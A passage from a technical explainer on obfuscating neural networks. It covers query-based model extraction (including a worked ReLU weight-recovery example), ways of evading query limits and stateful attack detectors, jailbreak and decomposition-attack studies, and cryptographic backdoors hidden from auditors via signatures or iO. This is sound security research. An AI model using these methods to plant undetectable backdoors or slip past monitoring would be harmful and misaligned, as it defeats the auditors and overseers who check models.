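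Computational hardness can also keep the developer from finding a robust classifier. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) constructs a task where a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, but a broad class of efficient learning methods cannot find it. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, strengthened the result using a standard cryptographic assumption. In their version, the robust classifier tolerates changes as large as the inputs, but learning it is computationally hard. These tasks are as artificial as the ones with signatures, so they do not show whether hardness helps the attacker or the developer more when a developer trains a classifier on photographs.

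## Can the model be rebuilt from its answers?

Query attacks search for inputs that fool a model. An attacker can also use the model's answers to build a copy, then use white-box methods on the copy. In the extreme case, an efficient algorithm can learn every program in a class exactly from queries. Barak and colleagues note that such a class is trivially obfuscatable, even under the strongest definition of a virtual black box. The obfuscator runs the learning algorithm on the original program and outputs the learned program. Anyone with black-box access could have produced the same program, so it reveals nothing beyond what that access already reveals.

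If people can learn a network this way, its developer could publish readable weights and still fully meet the virtual black-box standard. The published network would lack some leftovers of training, such as the switched-off unit that resembled a photograph, because no answer depends on them. But anyone could read everything that does affect the answers. Obfuscation can therefore hide a network only to the extent that the network resists extraction.

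Copies differ in how faithful they are. An exact recovery has the original's weights, apart from differences that no query could detect. A functional copy gives almost the same outputs as the original, mistakes included, whatever its weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, define this with two small numbers, ε and δ. A network g is a functional copy of f if, for a random input x from some set,

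Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

A substitute only does the same job about as well, and may make different mistakes.

### Finding a neuron by its kink

Carlini and colleagues treat extraction as a form of codebreaking. Like many ciphers, a network alternates secret linear steps with simple, public nonlinear ones, and the attacker chooses inputs that help reveal the secret steps. Cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers to resist such attacks, but developers design networks mainly to be accurate. Carlini and colleagues point out that the attack also applies to obfuscated models released to the public, because it needs only queries.

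It works on ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. The graph of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and at each kink some neuron switches on or off. The simplest example has one neuron:

f(x) = a·max(0, w·x + b).

Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the secret values are a = 5, w = (2, −1) and b = −3. The attacker can find the kink and read off the weights as follows:

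1. Hold x₂ at 0 and measure the slope at x₁ = −8 and x₁ = 8, using two nearby queries each time. The slopes are 0 and 10, so there is a kink in between.
2. Measure the slope at the midpoint, x₁ = 0. It is still 0, so the kink lies between 0 and 8. After 30 such halvings, the attacker has located the kink at x₁ = 1.5 to within about 0.00000002.
3. Measure the slopes for both inputs on either side of the kink. They are (0, 0) on one side and (10, −5) on the other. The difference, (10, −5), is a·w.
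4. Work out the bias. At the kink, w·x + b = 0, so a·b = −10 × 1.5 = −15.

The attacker now has f(x) = max(0, 10x₁ − 5x₂ − 15), which is correct everywhere. No query can reveal whether a is 5 and w is (2, −1), or a is 1 and w is (10, −5), but the copy works equally well either way. As *Normal Alignment* (2026) explains, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any positive c, so a positive factor can move from a neuron's own weights to the weights that follow it without changing the output.

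The sign of a neuron's weights is harder to find. In the example, the flat side shows where the neuron is off. In a larger network, other neurons add slopes of their own on both sides, so the attacker sees only that the slope changes by (10, −5). A neuron that switches on in the opposite direction would cause the same change, because

max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z),

and the extra z could come from other neurons. The attacker therefore needs one more bit of information for each neuron. Trying every combination of signs for a layer of 256 neurons would take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

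### Deeper networks

In a network with several layers, the attacker finds kinks from every layer and has to sort them by layer. Carlini and colleagues apply the first-layer procedure to every kink. Kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights, while kinks from deeper layers give weights that do not match. With the first layer's weights, the attacker can calculate that layer's output for any input and repeat the attack on the rest of the network.

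Errors grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer becomes 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. The attack therefore includes a step that makes earlier results more precise. Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit classifier with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. That network had only one hidden layer. The deepest network they extracted had three hidden layers and 1,110 weights.

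Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed how to recover the signs in polynomial time. At a kink, the attacker nudges the input so that the target neuron's value changes a lot, first in one direction and then in the other. The neuron blocks the change if it is off and passes it towards the output if it is on. Other neurons blur the result, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 kinks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that a 256-core computer could recover all the signs in a network with 1.25 million weights and eight hidden layers in about half an hour.

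That experiment assumed that the attacker had already recovered everything except the signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating the Deep* that this first stage had generally failed in practice beyond the third hidden layer. They fixed several of the problems and carried out the first complete polynomial-time attack, on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each.

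Liu and colleagues' copies were very accurate on about three quarters of the inputs, with relative errors below 0.04%. The share of weights recovered can overstate how accurate a copy is on the rest. For a digit network, the attack recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output, but the output depended on at least one missing weight for about 25% of inputs, and on one particular missing weight for 11%. When Liu and colleagues doubled the width of each layer to 16 neurons, the attack stalled at the seventh layer.

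### Recovering weights from labels

If the model returns only a label, the attacker cannot measure slopes. But the decision boundary between two labels is also made of flat pieces, and it bends where it crosses a neuron's kink. The attacker can follow the boundary and use its bends in place of the kinks.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack that aims to build a functional copy of a network from its output labels alone. It worked on networks with up to 100,000 weights, but only with four or fewer hidden neurons, and its running time grew exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) then described a polynomial-time attack and reported extracting an image classifier with 935,370 weights and 832 hidden neurons.

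*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) qualifies that result. It found that some neurons in trained networks are on for almost every input. To find such a neuron's kink, an attacker needs an input that switches it off, and the number of queries this takes can grow exponentially with depth. Leaving the neuron out spoils the recovery of later layers. The paper's solution is to recover the neuron's weights in combination with those of the next layer, which works because a neuron that is always on passes its value along unchanged.

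*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), by the same three researchers, points out that on trained networks, the 2024 attack found its signs by reading the network's internal values, which a real attacker would not see. The paper replaces this step with a method that needs no further queries. The boundary tilts differently on each side of a bend, and the neuron's weights contribute to the tilt only on the side where the neuron is on. Comparing the tilts at about 50 bends is usually enough to tell which side that is.

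This method produced what appears to be the first complete label-only attack on trained networks with several layers. The table lists the complete attacks, all of which used only the network's answers.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Exact output | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025, digits | Exact output | 8 of 8 neurons | 6,800 | 300 million |
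| Liu and colleagues, 2025, photographs | Exact output | 8 of 8 neurons | 25,000 | 930 million |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Label | 4 of 16 neurons | 13,500 | 5 billion |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Label | 6 of 16 neurons | 14,100 | 106 billion |

The last attack took about 7.5 million queries per weight. The label-only copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs, but these inputs were random noise rather than pictures.

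### The distance to real models

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and is attacking a network that calculates with 64-bit precision. Researchers have begun to relax these assumptions, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the first. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that the polynomial-time attacks do not work on the networks it studies, which are larger, calculate with 16-bit numbers, and are convolutional, a type commonly used for images.

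To obfuscate a network, the developer has to convert it into a circuit with a fixed number of bits, which limits how precisely an attacker can choose inputs. If each input has 16 bits, the attacker cannot change it by less than 1/65,536, and so cannot locate a kink to within 10⁻⁸. Known attacks might therefore fail on an obfuscated network even if they worked on the 64-bit original. This protection would come from the rounding, though, and a developer could round the inputs just as easily on an ordinary server.

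Language models are even harder to rebuild from their answers. Carlini and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, write that the one assumption their attack needs is that the network is piecewise linear. The attack works by finding kinks, and a network built from smooth functions has none. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list two further open problems: transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and inputs such as text, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts.

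### Networks that nobody can learn from queries

Some networks resist extraction for a deeper reason than cost or rounding. With two hidden layers, a network can already hide a neuron from any search for kinks. Let the first layer squeeze each of 128 inputs into the range from 0 to 1, using

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

A second-layer neuron then adds up how closely the squeezed inputs match a secret 128-bit pattern, and switches on only if the total exceeds 127. This requires the squeezed inputs to be very close to one pattern out of 2¹²⁸, so an attacker has almost no chance of finding the kink where the neuron switches on.

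Recovering this network exactly is infeasible, but making a functional copy is easy, because a copy without the hidden neuron is right on practically every input. Making a functional copy is infeasible only if the network is also unpredictable on ordinary inputs. Chen and colleagues achieve this by building a pseudorandom function into a ReLU network, which is how they prove the earlier result on the hardness of learning from queries.

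The difficulty in their proof is that a pseudorandom function takes bits, whereas an attacker can submit any real numbers, including ones that might expose the network's inner workings. The network therefore converts each number to a bit according to its sign, using a steep ramp, and calculates a penalty that is large whenever a number falls on the ramp. Its output is

F(z) = ReLU(f(bits of z) − penalty(z)),

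where f is the pseudorandom function. On the ramp the penalty forces the output to 0, and elsewhere the output depends only on the bits. Anyone could work out F's answer to any query from a single answer of f, since the penalty is public. An algorithm that learned F from queries would therefore also learn to predict f, which is infeasible if f is pseudorandom.

Choosing the queries helps an attacker a great deal. Chen and colleagues also show that two hidden layers are enough to make learning hard for an attacker who sees only random examples, under an assumption related to learning with errors. If the attacker can choose queries, nobody knows exactly how many hidden layers beyond the first are needed to make learning hard. Chen and colleagues connect this to the long-standing question of how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be.

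These theorems narrow the cases where general-purpose obfuscation of networks can help. If an attacker can learn a family of networks exactly from queries, obfuscating those networks hides nothing. If the family contains pseudorandom functions, an attacker can't learn every network in it from queries, but slightly deeper networks include the counterexample that no obfuscator can protect. Ordinary trained networks may avoid both problems, since a particular kind of network can be hard to copy exactly without containing the counterexample. But nobody has proved that they do, and the failure of current attacks on large networks is only weak evidence, because those attacks are recent and improving.

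### Partial copies and imitations

An attacker may gain a lot from recovering only part of a model. In *Span Recovery for Deep Neural Networks with Applications to Input Obfuscation*, Jayaram, Woodruff and Zhang (2020) look only for the directions in which changing the input can affect the first layer. For a first layer with k neurons and n inputs, they prove that on the order of k·n·log k queries reveal at least half of these directions, under mild conditions on the weights.

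In experiments, Jayaram and colleagues often found all the input directions that affect a network's output. One of their networks had 784 inputs and 80 neurons in its first layer, so changes along the remaining 704 directions had no effect. An attacker who knows those 704 directions can add any amount of noise along them without changing the output. Jayaram and colleagues used this to make pictures that look like noise to a person but that a network confidently labels as digits.

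*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and others, describes an attack that recovered the last layer of commercial language models. This layer multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If d is 2,048 and there are 50,000 tokens, the lists of scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. An attacker who collects slightly more than 2,048 complete lists can therefore work out d and recover the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

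"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovers a model's final layer from the scores it gives to tokens. The attacked services returned only a few scores at a time, but users could raise the scores of chosen tokens and so see the others. Recovering the layer cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, and the estimated cost for GPT-3.5 Turbo was under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. If an obfuscated model output every score, its recipient could run the attack without having to raise any. If the program instead chose the token itself and output only that, the recipient could not read the scores directly. Even a successful attack would not reveal the network's other layers.

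A competitor may not need the weights, because they can collect a chatbot's answers and train their own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models for this purpose. That is a tiny fraction of the 106 billion queries in the label-only attack on a network with 14,100 weights. Imitation takes fewer queries because the imitator does not try to reproduce every output, starts from a model that already has many of the same abilities, and gets a whole text in reply to each query.

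An imitation can perform well even if its internals differ from the original's, and for many attacks the difference does not matter. The attacker has the imitation's weights, so they can compute gradients and find adversarial examples, some of which will transfer to the original. They can also fine-tune the imitation or leave refusals out of its training data.

Obfuscation would still protect whatever a model's safeguards reliably withhold, because an imitator never sees the withheld material. It would also still hinder attackers with few resources. They could remove the safeguards from unobfuscated weights, but to imitate the model they would first need a capable model of their own, a large collection of answers and enough computing power to train on them.

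## Is a local copy as safe as a service behind an API?

Many developers offer a model only through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send queries to the developer's server. A perfectly obfuscated local copy would give the same answers and hide the weights just as well, but it would be less safe. With an API, the developer can limit how fast each customer sends queries, compare today's queries with last week's, and close the account of anyone who seems to be attacking the model. Anthropic could trace the distillation campaigns described earlier to fraudulent accounts because the messages passed through its servers.

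The developer can also change what runs on the server or withdraw the model. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can add a filter that screens every customer's queries the same day. In June 2026, during a dispute over US export controls, Anthropic's models went offline, according to an Axios report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed on his blog. People with an obfuscated copy on their own machines could have kept using it, along with any jailbreak that worked on it.

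### Counting queries on the attacker's machine

Suppose an obfuscated image classifier answers 1,000 queries a second on an attacker's computer. An attack that needs 300,000 queries then takes five minutes, and nobody else sees them. According to *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute at the time. With one account, the same attack would have taken nearly three hours, and Google could have recorded every query. Slowing the local program down helps less if the attacker can run copies on many machines. At one query a second, the attack takes three and a half days on one machine, or 50 minutes on 100 machines.

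An attacker can get around a query limit built into a local copy. An obfuscated circuit has no memory between runs, so it has to keep the count in a file on the attacker's machine. Encrypting the file stops the attacker from editing the count, but they can still copy the file. If the limit is 1,000 queries, they can save the file when the count is zero, use up the queries and then restore the saved file. Restoring it 299 times gives them 300,000 queries in total. They can also run many fresh copies at once. An expiry date fails too, because the program has to get the date from a machine that the attacker controls.

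### Detecting an attack from its queries

Query attacks on image classifiers usually send long runs of nearly identical images. Chen and colleagues built a detector for this pattern. A neural network condenses each new image to 256 numbers, and the detector calculates the image's average distance from the 50 most similar images the same account has sent. If the distance is below a threshold, the service closes the account. The threshold would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

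They tested the detector on a classifier that took small photographs and returned only labels. They also tried to evade it by "query blinding", altering each image before sending it so that the queries looked less alike but the answers remained useful. The attacker would need another account after each detection.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
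| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Gradient estimation, brightness changed | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Gradient estimation, images altered by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

An attacker with a single account would have to avoid detection entirely. If the service stored each query for 100 hours, waiting for the history to be deleted 97 times would take over a year. If it stored the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out the old ones with unrelated images, but at Google's prices this would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to $1,500. On a local copy, the attacker can erase the history instantly by restoring an earlier file, so building the detector into the obfuscated program would achieve little. The detector also cannot detect an attacker who searches for adversarial examples on a substitute model without querying the real one during the search.

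Later detectors stopped relying on accounts, which are often easy to create. One of them, Blacklight, compares each query with recent queries from all users and refuses to answer if it finds a close match. It stopped every attack in its designers' tests, but Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that an attacker can learn from each refusal something about which queries the detector treats as similar. Their attack uses the refusals to work out how far apart its queries must be, and replaces any query that the detector still rejects. The best versions succeeded almost 100% of the time against four detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues. Without these changes, the success rate against the strongest detector was near zero.

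A stricter detector would catch more of these attacks but would also turn away more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a broad class of such detectors. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tries to improve the trade-off by also looking at how the model's scores change over time. Honest queries can resemble each other, as frames from a surveillance camera do, but their scores should not show the pattern that arises when each query depends on the last answer. The detector caught up to 100% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, and withstood the attack by Feng and colleagues. An attack designed to evade the test of score changes might do better,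 and 6% is still a high rate for a service with millions of customers.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, beat safeguards deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI using queries alone. The attacks needed 660,000 and 800,000 queries, on accounts exempt from bans, and the study therefore recommends monitoring across many queries.

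In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind. It groups similar requests from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. They tested it on hacking tasks split into innocent-looking pieces and spread over many accounts. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to 1, the monitor caught 66% of the attacks while interrupting about 1.5% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that examined each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. The new monitor also caught people trying to develop jailbreaks, because they reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts.

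This works only if the pieces of an attack resemble each other or something else connects them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker whose accounts the service cannot connect. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless piece of a program. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the pieces elsewhere. The service's records are identical in both cases, so no analysis of the requests can distinguish them. In tests on 91 tasks, monitors were allowed to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated harmless requests. All ten monitors either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. Attackers who could retry after a refusal did especially well.

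Sun and colleagues conclude that a service also needs measures such as reliable identity checks or a cost for each new account, both of which a server can impose. Monitoring can't stop every attack, but it makes attacks slower and more expensive. An attacker with a local copy avoids monitoring entirely.

### Programs that answer only approved inputs

A developer could try to regain some control by making the obfuscated program reject most inputs. *Encrypted-Input Program Obfuscation* (Di Crescenzo, Bahler and McIntosh, 2020) proposes a program that works on encrypted inputs, with a key shared between whoever obfuscates the program and whoever encrypts the inputs. Someone who holds the program but not the key should be unable to make useful queries. Under standard assumptions, this method can hide every gate of any circuit of polynomial size. For decision trees, which reach an answer through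 a series of simple tests, the obfuscated program needs only a small constant factor more computation than the original.

The scheme was designed for cloud programs that process data from sensors. The sensors encrypt the data, and the attacker is someone in the cloud. A customer who runs a model at home, however, supplies the inputs. If the customer has the encryption key, they can query the model as often as they like, and if the developer keeps it, the customer has to contact the developer's server for every input. A sealed camera could hold the key instead, but it would encrypt whatever it saw, including an altered road sign, so the customer could still query the model through it. At 30 pictures a second, 300,000 queries would take less than three hours. This setup also assumes that nobody can extract the key from the camera.

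A digital signature could serve the same purpose. The obfuscated program would answer an input only if it came with the developer's signature, which the customer would get from a server. The server has to sign each particular input, because an attacker could record a general "permission granted" message and reuse it. Having the program issue a random challenge each time wouldn't prevent this, since an attacker who restores the same file and supplies the same random bits will get the same challenge, and the old reply will still work. Any random choices the model makes should also depend only on the input, so that running it again on that input reveals nothing new.

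An online check like this brings back rate limits and bans, and the developer can withdraw the model by refusing to sign. The server does much less work than if it ran the model, but the customer loses offline use and perhaps privacy. A hospital that wanted to keep patient records in the building would have to send out either the records or a hash of each one. Similar records have unrelated hashes, so a server that received only hashes could count the queries but not detect a run of similar ones. The check also depends on an obfuscator strong enough to stop the customer from removing it. Virtual black-box obfuscation would be strong enough, but nobody knows whether iO would be for a real model.

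The online check could run on a blockchain instead of the developer's server. According to Unchained, Vitalik Buterin argues that obfuscation alone cannot stop people from copying a program, and that blockchains are well placed to fill this gap. A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together, so one customer cannot roll it back. An obfuscated program could require proof that the blockchain had recorded a query before answering it. The customer would then not depend on one company's server, but would still have to go online for every query. The system would be secure only as long as attackers could not forge or rewrite the record.

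### One-time programs

Hardware can limit the number of queries without any online contact. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) proposed programs that run on one input of the user's choice and then stop working. Software alone cannot do this, because users can copy it and run it again. The construction therefore adds a simple device called a one-time memory, which holds two keys and releases only the one the user chooses.

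The rest of the program is a garbled circuit. The developer gives every wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate so that its input labels decrypt only the correct output label. With one label for each input bit, the user can run the circuit and learns only the final answer. A user with both labels for any input bit could run the circuit on more than one input, so the developer puts each pair of input labels in its own one-time memory.

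The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, that memory the device never reads does not leak, and that nobody can reset the single bit that marks the device as used. These assumptions are weaker than those an enclave requires, and the user needs no server. But classifying one 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image would use up 6,272 memories, one for each bit of the image. Each run also needs a new garbled circuit, which typically takes about 32 bytes per gate. A small language model needs a trillion gates per token. Even if better design cut that to a tenth, the developer would have to supply over three terabytes for each token.

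Eldridge, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware*, replace the special memories with "counter lockboxes", which many phones already contain. A lockbox protects a key with a password and deletes the key after too many wrong guesses. In their basic construction, several lockboxes guard the two labels for each input bit. Some have the password 0 and others 1, in random order, and each allows one attempt. The user tries their chosen bit on all of them, which opens the lockboxes for one label and destroys the keys for the other. Getting both labels would require guessing every password correctly. A more efficient version needs only a constant number of lockboxes per input bit, which Eldridge and colleagues consider practical for small to modest inputs. Some cloud companies also offer lockboxes, but using them means contacting a server again.

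Quantum states offer another approach, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring it usually changes it. But Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila showed in 2013 that quantum states can't limit a deterministic program to one input (discussed in *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited*, 2024). If an input has only one possible answer, reading that answer barely disturbs the state. The user can then run the computation backwards, recover the original state and try another input. So this approach can't protect a classifier that always gives the same image the same label.

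A chatbot that chooses its words at random is more promising. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2024) describes a scheme that gives the user a quantum token that can sign one input. An obfuscated program answers only signed inputs, and a hash of the input and signature determines its random choices. If the answer is sufficiently unpredictable, reading it uses up the token. The token's size does not depend on the model's, and the developer can send tokens in advance for offline use. However, the proof assumes an ideal black-box obfuscator and requires every input to have many possible answers, none likely.

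Real chatbots often don't meet that last requirement. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs*, explain that if some feature of the answer is certain, a user can learn that feature for several inputs with one token. Someone testing jailbreaks may only want to know whether the model refuses, and for many prompts it almost always refuses or almost never does. A single token might therefore let them test many prompts, although they could read only one full answer.

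*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a counter that works on the attacker's machine. Its quantum program keeps an internal state that the user can neither copy nor roll back, and it stops after a fixed number of steps. The token hardly grows as that number rises, and the developer does not need to stay online. The construction requires quantum hardware and idealised obfuscation, and the paper leaves removing the idealisation to future work. The limit covers only answers that the user has learned, so predictable answers probably remain a problem.

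Even a perfectly enforced query limit would not separate attackers from honest customers. A company that needs a million answers a month would need a program that allows a million, and an attacker could buy the same program. A program that keeps a record of past queries could in principle include a detector and stop answering when the queries looked suspicious. But the detector could check only the queries to its own copy, and an attacker could spread an attack over several copies.

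## Does obfuscation also hide a model's faults from its defenders?

Obfuscation hides a model's workings from everyone who receives it, including customers and auditors who want to check it for faults. This matters most when the developer is dishonest, because they can plant a backdoor in the model before obfuscating it. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if the developer uses iO, no efficient test of the finished model can detect the backdoor.

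Their example is a bank that hires a consultancy to build a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds that it predicts defaults well. But the consultancy has built in a way to get any application approved by changing small details, such as a few dollars of salary. It can then sell "guaranteed approval" to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests will not reveal this, because ordinary applications don't contain those changes.

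### Backdoors that queries cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began the study of backdoors with a cryptographic proof of undetectability. One of its constructions works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. A dishonest developer alters the classifier to check whether the last digits of each input, which hardly matter, form a valid signature of the leading digits. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the developer wants. Otherwise it answers as before. To trigger the backdoor, the developer signs the leading digits and writes the signature into the last ones.

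Without the signing key, nobody can produce a valid signature, so no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. Reading the code doesn't help find such an input, but it shows that the classifier checks signatures, which an unaltered loan model would not need to do. The proof of undetectability therefore covers only defenders with black-box access.

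A virtual black box would limit every defender to what queries reveal. Suppose a developer could turn both the honest and the altered classifier into virtual black boxes of the same size. Anything a test could detect from the code, a simulator could detect from queries alone. But the simulator cannot distinguish the two classifiers by querying them, so the test would fail too.

The signature backdoor also limits what anyone can certify about robustness. Even if a training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a dishonest developer could add the backdoor to one of them. Every input would then have an adversarial example, but nobody without the signing key could find one. No efficient algorithm can use queries to tell the original classifier from the backdoored one, so an efficient certifier that relies on queries must approve both or reject both. Goldwasser, Kim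 and colleagues point out that this is true of any possible robust training method.

Having the weights does not always help. Another construction in the same paper applies to classifiers of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ),

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random and training sets only the wᵢ. The dishonest developer chooses the random numbers so that adding one secret vector to x turns the angle inside every cosine by about half a circle. Each cosine then changes sign, and so does the verdict. Telling these numbers from honest random ones would mean solving a variant of learning with errors. Even someone with all the weights and the training data therefore cannot detect the backdoor efficiently.

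Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can learn this backdoor's secret vector by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that people who don't know the vector can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The construction covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it left open whether a developer could hide a backdoor from white-box inspection in networks generally.

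### How iO hides a backdoor

Kalavasis and colleagues found a way to hide a backdoor in any network that its developer obfuscates. The developer converts the network into a Boolean circuit, adds the backdoor, applies iO and converts the result back into a network.

The backdoor uses a public pseudorandom generator G that stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long. The developer picks a secret seed s\*, computes r = G(s\*), and puts r into the circuit together with the public key of a signature scheme. The circuit reads the last digits of every input as a possible seed s and a possible signature σ. Its output is

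- the developer's chosen answer, if G(s) = r and σ is a valid signature of the leading digits;
- C(x), in every other case.

Suppose a loan application consists of 54 numbers, each stored with 24 binary digits. The developer keeps the first 12 digits of each number unchanged and uses the last 12 for the trigger. This gives the trigger 648 digits, enough for a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature. No number changes by more than 1/4,096 of its range, so a salary on a scale from $0 to $200,000 changes by less than $49.

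Without the signature check, anyone who saw one doctored application could reuse the trigger by copying the seed into another. The check prevents this by also requiring a signature of the new application's leading digits, which only the developer can make.

The check on the seed makes the backdoor undetectable, but the proof has to overcome an obstacle. The honest circuit and the backdoored one give different answers when an input contains the trigger, and iO promises nothing about circuits that compute different functions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had remarked in 2022 that the guarantees of iO seemed too weak for this purpose. Kalavasis and colleagues get around the problem with a third circuit:

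1. Start with the backdoored circuit, which contains r = G(s\*). With a 128-bit seed, r has 256 bits.
2. Replace r with a truly random 256-bit string. If a test could notice the change after obfuscation, it could also tell the generator's outputs from random strings. Someone given a string of either kind would only have to build the circuit around it, obfuscate the circuit and run the test. A secure generator makes this infeasible.
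3. Count the seeds. There are 2¹²⁸ of them, so at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings are outputs of G. A random string is one of these with probability at most 1/2¹²⁸. Otherwise no input can pass the check, and the backdoor can never fire.
4. A circuit whose backdoor can never fire gives the same output as C on every input. If the developer pads C to the same size, iO makes the two indistinguishable.

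Putting the steps together,

iO(working backdoor) ≈ iO(dead backdoor) ≈ iO(C).

As before, converting the circuits back into networks does not weaken this guarantee.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the developer can't replace the generator with a hard logic puzzle that has a solution in the backdoored circuit and none in the honest one. A tester could have the solution to any particular puzzle built in, so the developer would need to draw puzzles at random from a source that makes them reliably hard. Nobody knows whether the standard logic puzzles are hard when drawn this way, but a secure generator provides that hardness by definition.

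The proof holds even if the bank knows the honest model. The definition of iO covers attackers who know both circuits, so the test fails even for an auditor who compares the obfuscated file with the plain, honest network. The auditor could run both on as many inputs as they liked and would find no difference beyond rounding.

### What the result assumes

The theorem assumes a secure iO and that honest developers obfuscate their models too. If they all released plain weights, customers could treat obfuscation as a warning sign. Bogdanov and colleagues criticise the construction for this second assumption, because its honest models are less natural than ordinary networks. But the assumption would hold if developers adopted obfuscation to protect their weights.

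Honest developers would also have to pad their circuits to leave room for a backdoor. The loan model would need little padding, because the backdoor consists of two checks and a fixed answer.

The padding could be much larger for a language model, because in that version the circuit contains an honest model and a complete malicious one, and the trigger switches between them. An honest circuit would need padding as large as the malicious model, or less if the malicious behaviour were a small change, such as skipping a filter. Since text has no last digits to alter, the trigger has to be hidden in the wording. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest using a correctly spelled word for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. They leave out the signature in this version, so anyone who recognised a triggering prompt could reuse its seed.

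Nobody can yet obfuscate a useful network with iO, so this attack isn't yet possible as described. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether the faster, unproven kinds of obfuscation could hide a backdoor in practice.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance might still notice when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

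1. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A trigger x\* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f\* that gives a different answer from f on x\* but disagrees with f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability 1/2, and has to decide which. The defender can read the function's full description.

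The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could choose it to suit the backdoor, and no defence would be possible.

One defence is to train a new model on the given function's outputs for random inputs, then check whether the new model agrees with the function on the suspicious input. If ε is one in a billion and training takes a million examples, the chance that any example has an altered output is about 0.1%, so the new model will probably predict f's output. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote.

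With unlimited computing time, a defence of this kind works whenever ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible combination. An efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn that type of function.

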